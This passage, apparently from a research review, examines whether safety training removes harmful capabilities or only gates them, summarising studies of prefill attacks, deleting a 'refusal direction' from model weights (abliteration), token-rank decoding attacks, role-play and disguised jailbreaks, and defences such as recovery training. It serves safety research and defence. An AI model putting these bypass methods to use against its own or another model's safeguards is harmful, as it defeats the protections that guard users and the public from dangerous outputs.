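The largest test is by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) of the research institute FAR.AI, in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They tested 50 models from six developers, mainly on 179 unmistakably harmful requests, most of which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 openings, five versions each of 23 kinds.

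Two language models judged the answers. An attack counted as a success only if one judge rated the answer's help towards the harmful aim at 0.8 or more out of 1 and the other classed the answer as harmful. Neither judge saw the opening, so an answer got no credit for text the attacker had supplied.

The baseline was 115 attempts at each request without a prefill. This baseline matters because repeated sampling alone can get a model to comply. DeepSeek-R1 reached a success rate of 83% without any prefill, and most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also complied easily. For those models, a high success rate under prefilling is mainly a sign that their refusals were already weak. The results for Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models are more informative because these models refused most reliably at baseline.

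With prefills, nearly all the recent models answered close to 100% of the requests under at least one opening. The most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, answered 75%. This is a sensible measure of the risk from a persistent attacker, but it counts a request as answered if any of 115 attempts succeeded. With only the five versions of the most effective kind of opening, the rate was 74% for GLM-4.7, over 90% for several other models, and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

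Success rates also varied widely with the kind of opening. The most effective kind averaged 73.7% across six recent models, while one of the plainest averaged 19.6%. If these models' refusals depended only on their first few words, any fluent opening that replaced those words should have worked about equally well. Safety training seems to reach somewhat further into the response in the newer models than it did in Llama 2, but not far enough to stop an attacker who can try several openings.

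Within most families, larger and smaller models were about equally vulnerable, but in one Qwen family the larger models were easier to attack. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and methods matter more than the number of parameters. This is a concern because a larger model usually contains more information that an attacker could use.

When the prefill came at the start of the reasoning, several models that reason before answering wrote well-organised harmful instructions there and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues reasonably counted these as successful attacks, because the attacker can read the reasoning. The harmful capability was available, and the models could still refuse, but they did so too late. This late refusal is what a fallible disposition to refuse would predict, rather than a simple gate that stays open once the model is past the opening.

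OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B mostly resisted openings placed in its reasoning. It would label the request as disallowed and refuse, and the best of 115 attempts worked on 25% of requests. When the attack made the model answer without reasoning first, the success rate rose to at least 99%. Much of this model's safety evidently depends on reasoning about the request before answering, which an attacker with the weights can prevent.

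### Accuracy under a supplied opening

Struppek and colleagues also gave three of the models harmless questions with prefills, to see whether the attack damaged their abilities. They used MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy in mathematics under most kinds of opening, and largely kept their accuracy in science. gpt-oss-120B scored 96.2% in mathematics without a supplied opening. When it could not reason first, almost every kind of opening lowered this score by between 10 and 54 percentage points, and its science score fell by 14.8 points on average. An opening designed for this model let it go on reasoning and still drew harmful answers to 92.2% of the requests, but lowered its scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. Most of the earlier loss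 therefore came from skipping the reasoning rather than from the forced opening.

A poor answer under a prefill is therefore weak evidence that safety training removed a capability. Even a good answer may fall short of the best the model can do. The Qwen models' answers under general-purpose prefills were usually less detailed than those from copies of the models that had been edited to stop refusing.

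Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, since that would take experts in sensitive subjects. They expect most of the answers to be right because the models are accurate on harmless questions. That seems a fair practical guess, but it is circular as support for gating. Under the removal hypothesis, training removed harmful knowledge specifically, which would leave algebra scores unchanged. The requests were also fairly general and needed little reasoning, so success on them doesn't establish that a model could help with a difficult technical step.

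### Longer openings

A short opening tests whether a model recovers from a bad start. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a ByteDance-led paper, used openings of up to thousands of tokens to test whether models still refuse once a harmful answer is well under way. The openings came from a GPT model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests at length, with answers averaging over 3,500 tokens. The model under test received the first part of each answer, and its next 50 tokens were searched for a refusal.

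Supplying only 25 harmful tokens cut the refusal rate on AdvBench requests from nearly 100% to below 10% in the open models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 continued to refuse with longer openings, but its refusal rate was below 25% after 100 tokens. These figures measure only refusals, and by that point another model has written much of the harmful content.

The table gives refusal rates for Google's Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens on four sets of requests. "Recovery training" is the method Qi and colleagues used to teach a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

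| Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Start-of-turn marker inserted midway | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Model asked whether its response was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |

The team concludes that recovery training only moves the failure point deeper into the response, because refusals declined steadily as the supplied text grew. This slightly understates the result. Qi and colleagues trained on openings of at most 100 tokens. If the Gemma version used the same range, its training generalised to longer openings, since it still refused about half the time when the opening was five times as long as any it had seen, whereas the original model almost never refused. Bach and colleagues would expect some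 decline, since they argue that safety training acts more weakly on later positions.

Further training also undid most of the recovery. After 50 steps on ordinary, harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. This suggests that recovery had not become part of how the model generally handles harmful text.

### A judgment that the model does not use

The third row of the table comes from changing how the program runs the model, without changing the model's weights. Every so often, the program pauses the answer, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program ends the answer. Otherwise, it discards them and continues the answer.

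The marker restored refusal in 79% to 94% of cases on Gemma after 500 harmful tokens, and in over 95% on Claude Sonnet 4. It worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, which would make sense if the marker can only bring out a tendency that training has already created.

The natural interpretation is that the model could still judge the exchange to be harmful but did not use that judgment while writing. Deciding whether to answer is a different task from continuing a paragraph, and refusal training had mostly taught the model to make that decision at the start of its turn. On this account, a prefill takes the model past the point where it would normally decide.

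A simpler explanation is that the model might just repeat its original refusal, without assessing anything it has written since. The harmful request is still in the text, and the marker puts the model back in the position where it learned to refuse such requests. Refusing for this reason would be gating in a literal sense, because whether the model refuses would depend on its position in the conversation.

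In the team's tests with adversarial prompts, the wording of the prompt had already led the model to start its turn without refusing, so there was no original refusal to repeat. Inserting the marker later still stopped more attacks than recovery training did, which suggests that the harmful answer itself had given the model new grounds for refusing. But the program checked every 25 tokens, and a refusal at any check ended the attack, so some of the gain may come from giving the model many chances to refuse.

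The marker doesn't cause refusals by itself. The method stopped at most 0.6% of Gemma's answers on seven sets of harmless questions, and 6.2% on innocent questions that sound dangerous. Gemma also nearly always recognised that its previous response was harmful when the team asked it directly (bottom row of the table). Together, these results make it likely that the model can assess its own text when prompted, although it could still see the request in both cases, which could account for part of the effect.

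This makes the gating and disposition views harder to separate. The models' tendency to refuse extended well beyond the first few tokens, as the disposition hypothesis requires. In ordinary generation, however, that tendency seldom had an effect except at the start of the model's turn, which is the kind of dependence the gating hypothesis describes.

### What remains after recovery training

Recovery training makes a refusal the most likely continuation of a harmful opening, but it doesn't have to change the order of the alternatives much. Suppose that after some opening a model gives one harmful continuation a probability of 60%, another 30%, and everything else 10%. Training then moves 99% of the probability to a refusal and shrinks the rest in proportion. The top harmful continuation now has a probability of 0.6%, so ordinary sampling will almost never produce it, but it still ranks second,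 behind the refusal.

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2026), an ICML paper, reports that real models are vulnerable in this way. The researchers took models with recovery training and extended the prefill attack to skip the likely tokens that lead to a refusal and choose less likely ones, which effectively recovered harmful content. The training had changed what the models would normally write after a bad start, but someone who controls how tokens are picked could still easily get a harmful answer.

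Such an attacker does some of the writing, since each choice of token adds a little information. In principle, an expert could use these choices to spell out an answer that the model doesn't know. An attacker without that knowledge can only steer the model away from refusing, so any accurate facts in the resulting text must come from the model.

The proposed remedy adds a term to the training that regulates the model's attention to the harmful opening. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The added term is meant to make the model match the ranking of tokens in the recovery examples as well as their probabilities, so that harmful continuations rank lower instead of staying just below the refusal. Under the extended attack, the remedy improved the average StrongREJECT score by up to 4.7 times across three open models.

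A model that attends less to a harmful opening is less likely to continue it, but this approach does not target the model's knowledge of the subject. The method makes safety training harder to bypass, and the improvement is not evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

### Whether a forced opening only tests consistency

Prefill experiments face an objection that doesn't apply to translated requests. According to Do, prefill attacks work because models tend to continue a text as it began, which is the consistency that Lyu and colleagues described. If that is the only reason they work, the experiments measure how strongly a model follows the opening it is given, and reveal little about what the model tends to do when it writes the whole response.

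Harmless preferences are a good test of how strong this effect is. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,527 either-or questions on topics such as indie games versus blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then supplied roughly the first 25 words of an answer that favoured the other option.

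By their figures, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in at most about a fifth of cases. When they supplied a passage of reasoning instead, it did so in 48.6%. These questions didn't involve safety training, and the model's preferences were stable, yet a short opening usually overrode them. So when a model continues a harmful answer after a prefill, that doesn't show that its tendency to refuse was unusually weak, because a prefill would have overridden many of its other tendencies too.

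The objection therefore weakens prefill results as evidence about disposition. It weakens the claim that capabilities survive much less, because gating concerns what the model can still do under some condition. If a model writes competent instructions that were not in the prompt or the opening, it has the capability, whatever caused it to write them. Consistency with the opening can explain why the model continues in the tone of a chemistry answer, but not why the chemistry is correct. A model that had lost the knowledge would continue just as consistently, but with confident errors.

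This reply depends on somebody checking the content, and neither Struppek and colleagues nor the *Any-Depth Alignment* team did so.

Safety training can weaken a model's tendency to stay consistent with the opening it is given. Recovery training did this in Llama 2, and gpt-oss-120B usually rejected a harmful opening placed in its reasoning.

Newer models sometimes notice the insertion, which complicates the test in the opposite direction. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, it correctly flagged 9% to 35% of the openings that went against its preferences, depending on how they had inserted the text. It never flagged text that was its own. Across all the models, noticing an insertion was largely unrelated to resisting it (a correlation of 0.08). When the transcript showed an assistant behaving badly, Opus 4.5 disowned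 the inserted turns 88% of the time, though there were no genuine transcripts of its own misconduct for comparison. A model that breaks off after a prefill may thus be refusing a harmful request or rejecting words it doesn't recognise as its own, and a count of refusals can't distinguish the two.

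## Refusal removed by deleting one direction inside the model

Prompts and prefills change the text a model reads. Anyone with the model's weights can instead change its internal computation, and so test whether refusal can be removed without changing the model's other behavior. This also avoids two problems with prefills, because it adds no opening that the model might continue for consistency and no inserted text that it might detect.

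### A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, which successive layers of the network read and update. These numbers, called activations, can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts such as sentiment or topic as directions in that space.

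Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They gave a model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged its activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r}\;=\;\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this difference at many points in the network and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. To delete the direction, they removed from every activation **x** the part that lies along it:

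$$\mathbf{x}'\;=\;\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{x})$$

Here **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1, and **r̂**ᵀ**x** is a number that measures how far **x** extends in that direction. In two dimensions, if **r̂** is (0.6, 0.8) and **x** is (5, 0), that number is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from **x** leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to **r̂**. In a real model, **x** has thousands of dimensions, and the same subtraction removes only one.

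### Deleting the direction and adding it

A difference between averages is only a correlation, so Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the models' behavior in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Deleting the direction made the models stop refusing most of 100 harmful requests. For Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding **r** to the activations instead made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

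After the deletion, Llama-3 8B could still write out its usual refusal when asked to repeat it, so the deletion did more than block stock phrases. When asked which of five requests it should reject, the edited model picked the same three as the original, though its reasons no longer made sense.

Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent change to the weights can have exactly the same effect as deleting the direction while the model runs. People now call such edits abliteration. Most other behaviour did not change. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic fell by less than 1% on average, and for most models the changes were too small to tell from noise.

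This is the most direct evidence so far that safety training gates capabilities, because the edit adds no harmful content. Fine-tuning attacks, many-shot prompts and prefills usually supply harmful text, so some of the model's output might come from the attacker. Researchers find the refusal direction using harmful requests without answers, and deleting it only removes information, so any dangerous knowledge in the edited model was there before the edit.

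The result is much stronger evidence that capabilities survive safety training than that the training has only a narrow effect on the model. A general disposition to refuse could depend on a single direction just as well as a narrow gate could. The direction seems to work broadly, since Wang and colleagues found that one computed from English prompts controls refusal in many other languages.

Arditi and colleagues also found that the direction exists before safety training. In the four model families they checked, the base model's activations aligned with it for harmful requests but not for harmless ones, much as in the chat model. Safety training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced, which resembles the wrappers Jain and colleagues found in their small models. The name "refusal direction" may also be misleading. Arditi and colleagues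 acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger, and later work summarised in *Minionese* (2026) finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

Arditi and colleagues also tested a nonsense string that jailbreaks a small Qwen model when added to a request. With the string added, the activations for harmful requests had about as small a component along the refusal direction as those for harmless requests. A random string of the same length did not have this effect. The experiment covers only one string and one model, but it suggests that at least some prompt attacks turn off the same mechanism that the edit deletes.

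### Willing models that cannot do the task

A model that stops refusing may still be unable to give a useful answer. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, an edited Gemma 7B answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe based on harmless household ingredients.

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) tested ability separately, with a task whose results they could check. They gave 70 secure Python programs to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of coding models, and asked for versions open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. Twenty of the programs were fairly long web applications and 50 were short pieces of code. Each model tried each program three times, before and after an edit that removed refusal. Three automatic detectors looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers checked everything any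 detector flagged.

| Model and programs | Refused before edit | Succeeded before edit | Succeeded after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, web applications | 0.0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B, short code | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B, web applications | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7B, short code | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B, web applications | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| 14B, short code | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

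After the edit, refusals disappeared in every row except the first, where 1.7% remained. Before the edit, the largest model never produced a flawed program, so it looked incapable of the task, but it succeeded about nine times in ten once it stopped refusing. Deleting a direction could not have restored the skill if safety training had removed it.

The smallest model is a useful control because it rarely refused before the edit and did no better after it. In its failed attempts, it often copied the secure program and added a comment, or changed an unrelated part and left the database query safe. The edit therefore did not supply the skill, which makes it more likely that the 14B model already had it.

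On the web applications, the 7B model succeeded in about 81% of the cases it did not refuse before the edit, and in 90% of all cases after it. The programs it had refused therefore seem to have been no harder for it than the ones it had accepted.

Carleo and colleagues removed more than one direction from each model, so their results support the claim that refusal is separable from ability, but not the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. They also accepted an edited model only if it still wrote plausible code in a preliminary check, and would otherwise have redone the edit. This was sensible, because they couldn't have measured a model's original ability after damaging it, but it means we can't tell from the study how often such edits leave ability intact.

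The task is also an easy test of the claim that safety training gates capabilities, because the skill would be hard to remove without harming ordinary programming. Textbooks explain SQL injection so that programmers can prevent it, and any model that can write a secure query has learned most of what it needs to write an insecure one. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is rarer in training data and easier to separate from everyday skills, so success with SQL is weak evidence that that knowledge survives safety training.

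Removing refusal can also change a model's willingness to comply far more than its performance. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young (2026) cites a study in which deleting one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their results with Llama 2 are hard to reconcile with the claim that it is necessary. Llama 2 normally comes with a system prompt, standing instructions placed before the conversation, which tells it not to give harmful answers. The table shows how often the edited models gave harmful answers to 159 requests with and without those instructions.

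| Edited model | With default instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |

A written warning in the instructions restored most of the refusals in the larger Llama 2 models, even with the direction deleted. The same warning hardly affected the edited Qwen models, so its content does not explain the difference. The Llama 2 models could evidently refuse in response to instructions without using the deleted direction. Refusal in these models looks more like several tendencies that usually work together than a single switch.

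Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They looked for a cone, meaning all the directions one can make by adding up a few basic ones in any non-negative amounts:

$$\mathbf{r}=\lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1+\dots+\lambda_k\mathbf{b}_k,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

The basic directions **b** are at right angles to one another, so none duplicates another. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone and deleted them one at a time. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal.

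This refutes the idea that refusal occupies exactly one dimension, but it doesn't make refusal harder to remove. If deleting any one of several directions suppresses refusal, then refusal depends on all of them, and an attacker has more ways to remove it.

Different kinds of refusal also have different directions inside a model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 kinds, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability, and for missing details in the request. The directions for safety and content rules resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of the 11 produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers' explanation is that a shared core of internal features produces refusal, while other features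 shape its style. When they deleted directions instead of adding them, several components of refusal remained.

A single direction therefore works well for controlling refusal, but it doesn't fully describe how models refuse. The claim that safety training gates capabilities requires only that refusal can be disabled without destroying those capabilities, so the refusal mechanism may have several parts.

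### Side effects on unrelated decisions

That condition holds only approximately. Even in the original study, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so removing refusal may have directly caused part of the drop.

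Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether removing refusal affects a model's performance on a task unrelated to refusal. Each week for 18 weeks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall. Half of the 21,600 predictions came from the official versions of the models, and half from versions that one outside developer had edited to remove refusal. The official versions never refused the task, so there were no refusals for the edit to remove.

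The edited models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own predictions. A rising market can't explain the gap in predictions, because the original and edited models saw the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The edited models were no better at predicting, since every version did about as well as a coin flip.

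Fafuła's study shows that removing refusal has side effects, but it doesn't show that deleting the refusal direction in particular makes predictions more optimistic. Fafuła did not compare these edits with random edits of a similar size, and any disturbance to the weights might shift predictions that were already close to 50/50. The confidence figures also make it less convincing that the deleted direction carried a general sense of danger and that the models became bolder without it. The edited Qwen stated higher confidence in its predictions than the original, by 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the edited Gemma stated slightly lower confidence, by 0.008.

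Accuracy losses also vary. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four removal tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Changes in grade-school mathematics accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. Two of the tools changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average across three models, so removing refusal does not necessarily cause a large loss.

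More thorough removal can do much more damage to a model's capabilities. In the 2026 study, Young adjusted one method to suit the architecture of Gemma-4-31B. The adjustment lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by a further 19.9 percentage points, but the edited model's average score on five benchmarks was 21.4 points below the original's, and its score on one programming test fell by 53 points. As with prefills, a weak answer may therefore reflect damage from the attack.

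### Whether newer models resist the edit

If safety training has improved since 2024, refusal might now be harder to separate from the rest of the model. The developer of a newer method for removing refusal claims that deleting directions increasingly fails on recent models. The newer method adjusts many parts of the network, without looking for a direction, until the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones.

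In November 2026, Young tested the claim on five pairs of open-weight models, each pairing an older and a newer release from the same family. Every edit had the same search budget and the same limit on how far it could change the model's first word on harmless requests. Young then used the WildGuard classifier to count refusals of 972 harmful requests. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a positive number in the last two columns means that the newer model refused more often after the edit. The middle column of figures averages three direction-based methods, or four for the small Qwen pair.

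| Older and newer model | No edit | After deleting directions | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

Refusal clearly became harder to delete in only one model family, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. One direction-based method left the older OLMo model refusing 3.6% of requests and the newer one 65.0%. The two models refused about equally often before editing, so a higher starting rate does not explain the difference. The increase also appeared on different sets of requests and under a second judge. The second judge matters because the Allen Institute also made WildGuard, the first judge.

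The other increases are much less certain. When Young repeated the edits on the small Qwen pair with a different random seed, refusal rates moved by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the increase of 14.2 points under the newer method vanished. Young ran each edit of a larger model only once. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model already refused more than the older one before any edit, by about as much as it did after directions were deleted. The increase for Gemma came entirely from a set of malicious coding requests that Young compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma refused less than the older one after directions were deleted.

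Mistral Small is a counterexample to the developer's claim. The newer model refused considerably more often than its predecessor before the edit, but not after it. Mistral's changes made refusals more common but no harder to remove.

Even the OLMo model resisted only one kind of edit. The newer method left Olmo-3.1-32B refusing 10.8% of the requests, and a version edited and published by someone else refused only 0.7%. A published edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%. Both kept their average benchmark scores within a point of the originals. Refusal in these recent models can still be separated from the abilities that the benchmarks measure, though a standard edit no longer always does this.

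Young can't say why OLMo changed, because the paired models differ in architecture and training, and some also differ in size. One possible explanation is that training on more varied refusal openings spreads refusal over more dimensions, though this is based on work with a much smaller OLMo model.

Developers can also deliberately train for this resistance. Young's review describes a method that trains a model to refuse even while its refusal direction is suppressed. This reduced the success rate of such attacks on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. With another defence in the review, the edit still removes refusals, but most of the model's answers to hazardous requests are false.

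## Whether a jailbroken model still recognises harm

In a small test, Arditi and colleagues found that Llama-3 8B answered harmful requests after its refusal direction was deleted, but could still identify which requests it should reject. The test doesn't show whether other jailbreaks have the same effect. A jailbroken model might answer because it no longer recognises that a request is harmful, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway. Harmful capabilities could survive in either case, but only in the second does the model have the information it needs to refuse.

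### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those slightly later, after the markers that end the user's turn. They chose these points because models refused harmful requests much less often when the markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers, after the model has read the whole request.

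They sorted plainly worded requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The useful cases are the model's mistakes, since harm and refusal normally go together. To place a mistake with activation **h**, one can compute

$$s(\mathbf{h})=\cos(\mathbf{h},\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(\mathbf{h},\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each **μ** is the average for a group the model handled correctly, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay closer to other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, they lay closer to the harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused also switched sides. The earlier activations therefore seem to track harm,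 and the later ones what the model is about to do.

The later activations might still reflect a mistaken judgment of harm. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish them by refusals alone. They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model that judges the request harmful should then answer "Certainly", whereas one that is only pushed towards refusing is more likely to answer "No".

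| Request | Usual answer | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

If the refusal direction mainly represented harm, adding it should have produced "Certainly" in both rows. The result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment and that the refusal direction mostly affects its reply. The refusal direction could still carry some information about harm that the push towards "No" outweighed.

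Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector, which caught 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion on Qwen2, while the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. So the harm signal was usually still detectable in requests that the model had been persuaded to answer. The signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

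### Attacks that hide the harm

By contrast, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) found that effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the four chat models it mainly studied. These models are older and easy to jailbreak, and the study used 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests.

Attacks that weakened the harmfulness signal more were not clearly more successful. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* describes a role-play attack that worked on a Qwen model more than 96% of the time with a relatively small drop in the signal. Ball and colleagues also measured the average shift that each attack caused in the activations. Subtracting one attack's shift often restored refusals under quite different attacks, so the attacks have something in common. But the shifts remained almost as similar to one another after the researchers removed the part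 that opposed the harmfulness direction. Most of what the attacks share must therefore be something other than a weaker harmfulness signal, and a weaker refusal signal is an obvious candidate.

The type of attack may explain much of the disagreement. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under three attacks. One tells the model to play an unrestricted character, another uses a second model to rewrite the request until it works, and the third disguises the request as a programming task.

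| Attack | Harm signal after reading | Refusal signal after reading | Both signals while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted character | High | Low | High |
| Rewritten request | Low | High | High |
| Disguised as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The role-play attack left the model's recognition of harm intact. The other two attacks suppressed it, but the harm signal returned once the model was writing the harmful answer. This fits the evidence from prefills, where Gemma nearly always identified its previous response as harmful when asked.

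The model answered the rewritten requests even though its refusal signal was high. This fits poorly with Chua and colleagues' explanation that successful attacks suppress refusal before the answer begins. The recovery of the harm signal during the answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. They built the response-side harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly detect dangerous subject matter, which a harmful answer contains by definition. They also plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which shows the recovery at its strongest.

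Their training method, HARC, teaches a model to activate both directions together on harmful input. It cut average attack success to less than a quarter of its original level in both models. This gives some practical support to the idea that the two signals are merely badly connected, although HARC also includes ordinary refusal training, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Three routes to the same harmful answers

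Methods that make a model equally willing to answer harmful requests can differ greatly in what else they change. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared three ways of making Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B comply. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful requests with harmful answers. They trained a second copy by reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded the model's own responses for being harmful, with no example answers to imitate. They deleted the refusal direction from a third copy. All three methods produced scores near the maximum on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5.

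The researchers then asked each model to rate, without answering the same requests, how far each one broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether an answer would give usable harmful guidance. The models trained by reinforcement learning gave much the same ratings as the original models, although they answered those requests when asked directly. The fine-tuned models' ratings were much worse. Deleting the direction left Llama's ratings almost unchanged and made Qwen's somewhat worse.

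The reminder in the table is a short instruction to consider, before answering, whether the request is unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The last column gives the share of requests in a separate test set for which the model complied and its answer was validated as actually harmful.

| Model | Harm score | With reminder | Arithmetic | Programming | Valid harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
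| Qwen, original | | | 83.8% | 85.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 | 83.7% | 84.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen, direction deleted | Near 5 | Moderate fall | 84.7% | 84.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 4.8 | 4.1 | 74.6% | 71.3% | 54.0% |
| Llama, original | | | 76.9% | 68.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 | 77.5% | 68.9% | 66.4% |
| Llama, direction deleted | Near 5 | Larger fall | 77.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
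| Llama, fine-tuned | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 30.9% |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that a reminder works on models trained by reinforcement learning, because these models still recognise harm, but has a negligible effect on fine-tuned models. This is true of Qwen. In Llama, however, the reminder lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 2.4 points and the reinforcement-learning model's score by 2.3. The fine-tuned Llama was so badly damaged that its lower score may reflect confused answers instead of refusals, but in that case the comparison is weak evidence for or against recognition of harm.

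The routes also differed in how fully the researchers could restore refusal. They copied the original model's activity along the refusal direction into each altered model. This largely restored refusal in the models from which they had deleted that direction, partly restored it in those trained by reinforcement learning, and did not restore it in the fine-tuned ones. Reinforcement learning thus seems to have changed how the refusal signal affects the answer while leaving much of the signal in place.

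This route is the most informative about gating, because the training supplied no harmful answers and the models' general abilities mostly survived. It also spread easily. Training on eight requests from a single category of harm produced an average harm score of about 4.6 across 16 categories. As in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning attack, so little training probably changed a willingness that the categories share, not what the model knew. (Zhao and colleagues had similarly found refusal directions more consistent across kinds of harm than harmfulness directions.)

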